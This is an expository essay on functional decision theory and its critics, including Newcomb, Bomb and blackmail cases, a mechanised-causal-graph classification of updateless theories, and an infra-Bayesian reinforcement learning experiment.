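In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks some of the recommendations of functional decision theory (FDT) are insane. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face another such threat. Under FDT, the victim should refuse if people known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

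Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will sometimes refuse blackmail even when paying would lose less. In their version, a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, and makes the threat only if she expects the victim to pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it has received a threat by mistake and will lose $1,000,000. It would pay if her error rate were above 0.1%.

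MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a starker case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, simulated the agent, predicted it would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. The agent can see the bomb and will never meet another predictor. Under FDT, the agent should take Left.

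Taking Left is attractive as a policy. It saves $100 unless the predictor errs, so it is better than taking Right as long as burning to death is less bad than losing $10^{26}$. MacAskill objects that the agent no longer faces those odds. His principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs* says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields most. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay for purely selfish reasons must also reject this principle, since the hitchhiker, once in the city, knows exactly what paying and refusing would yield. But Bomb illustrates the drawback of rejecting it much more vividly.

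Abram Demski replied in a comment that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb, and that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. MacAskill had objected to this standard, arguing that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found they preferred hummus should not order avocado. Demski answered that a policy can respond to what the agent learns, and that "order whichever I turn out to like" is better by the original probabilities than "order avocado".

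Another commenter pointed out that Bomb does not specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty box, an agent that sees a bomb is responding to a different observation, so it can take Right without changing what the simulation did.

### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

An FDT agent has to suppose in turn that $F(x)$ has each of several values, although only one is mathematically possible. Schwarz raises three difficulties with this. First, in ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a false supposition. If $F$ in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that the opaque box is both empty and full. Second, the agent's credences would stop being coherent probabilities, because it would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while rejecting something they imply. Third, it is unclear what else to hold fixed. If a change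 in $F$'s output for one problem also changed its output for others, the agent might choose an act because of its advantages in some unrelated problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow from an unproved conjecture. The comparison is imperfect because a mathematician doesn't know that the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent may be almost sure what its own procedure recommends. For now, FDT requires someone to supply a graph of the logical dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider learning such graphs from observation perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses $a$ here", which might at least be true.

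It may also be unclear which systems run the agent's procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours shows none. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". He argues that the physical facts alone do not settle what the sign means, so they do not settle what an FDT agent should do either.

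Many predictors do not run anything like the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. On MacAskill's reading, an FDT agent should then take both boxes. Levinstein and Soares accept this for a predictor who uses only eye colour. FDT therefore does not support one-boxing in general, and MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the usual case for one-boxing does not depend on how the predictor works. He also doubts that the right choice could change abruptly as predictors gradually become more sophisticated.

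In Schwarz's Procreation case, someone else does run the procedure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. He is then worse off than a causal agent in his position, who would remain childless and happy.

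### Good policies and irrational acts

MacAskill proposes that causal theorists evaluate dispositions as well as acts, each by its own effects. The best disposition for someone who may need a lift from the desert is to pay drivers afterwards. Paying is still an irrational act, but it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. He compares this to ordinary morality, where someone who keeps promises without calculating the consequences may do more good than someone who calculates them every time.

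Yudkowsky and Soares would find it strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from a beloved daughter for fear that following it would make her poorer. MacAskill replies that the theory parents should hope their child follows depends on the world the child will live in. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, parents should hope for any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, and claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on its reasons. They concede that they have no precise definition of fairness.

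Schwarz also notes that among agents who already face a threat, causal agents do better, because they pay and avoid the threatened harm. If we also count how often agents receive threats, FDT agents may do better. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's later act is rational. Schwarz would rather change what an agent wants than how it decides. A causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would also deter blackmailers, though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

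### One notation for the rival rules

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the ideas that FDT combines. A *mechanised* causal graph has a second variable for each ordinary one, which sets how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the act $D$ is the agent's decision rule, $\tilde D$. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the act and, through the predictor's mechanism $\tilde P$, the prediction $P$:

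$$\tilde D \rightarrow D \rightarrow U \qquad\qquad \tilde D \rightarrow \tilde P \rightarrow P \rightarrow U$$

If $x$ is what the agent has observed, the three theories maximize

$$\text{EDT: } E[U \mid D = d,\, x] \qquad \text{CDT: } E[U \mid do(D = d),\, x] \qquad \text{FDT: } E[U \mid do(\tilde D = \tilde d)]$$

Conditioning on the act gives the agent evidence about its rule, and so about the prediction. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the prediction stays the same. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction.

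FDT's formula leaves out $x$. A theory that chooses a rule without conditioning on observations is *updateless*, and combining this feature with the three ways of evaluating options gives six theories:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
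| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The table shows that an updateless causal agent, using ordinary causation, gives the same answer to transparent Newcomb as FDT, so FDT's answer does not depend on its unusual view of mathematics. FDT's logical dependence matters in the twin case, because changing the physical copy of the decision rule in one agent's head would not affect its twin, but changing the output of their shared program would affect both.

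This helps FDT's supporters less than it might seem to. Updateless CDT avoids Schwarz's worry about impossible suppositions, but it is still open to MacAskill's objection that an agent should not ignore what it can see. Researchers could at least learn the model it needs by assigning decision rules at random to similar agents and observing the results, whereas nobody can yet say how to discover by experiment the logical dependence that FDT relies on. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT could probably replace FDT in practice, since it needs only correlations. It would also refuse the XOR blackmailer, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites.

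### Infra-Bayesian agents

Another group of researchers built an agent that evaluates policies. Manish Aryal and colleagues describe it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose models may all be false. An agent averages over possibilities when it has good grounds for their probabilities. When it has none, it keeps a set of models and judges each policy by the worst of them:

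$$\text{value of a policy} = \min_{(\lambda,\, \mu,\, b)} \big(\lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over possible histories, $f$ is the reward, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to $b$ the reward it had expected from them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. This resembles updatelessness. In each round, the agent compares a finite list of policies, including random ones, and draws its act from the best.

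In the Newcomb test, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's probability $p$ of one-boxing and, with accuracy $\alpha$, forecast one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha$. The average reward was therefore

$$10\,\big[p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\big] + (1 - p)$$

This increases with $p$ if $10(2\alpha - 1)$ is above 1, so one-boxing is best when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

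The result shows little about learning or worst-case reasoning, because the agent knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depended on its policy. An updateless causal agent with the same information would have made the same choices.

Worst-case reasoning mattered in a different test, with two levers that rewarded the agent 30% and 70% of the time. In risky worlds, the better lever could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the probability of a risky world at 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the odds.

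The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which one round does not change the next. So it cannot yet show how such an agent would learn that a predictor was responding to its policy, or how it would plan in a problem like the hitchhiker's, where the prediction comes before the payment.
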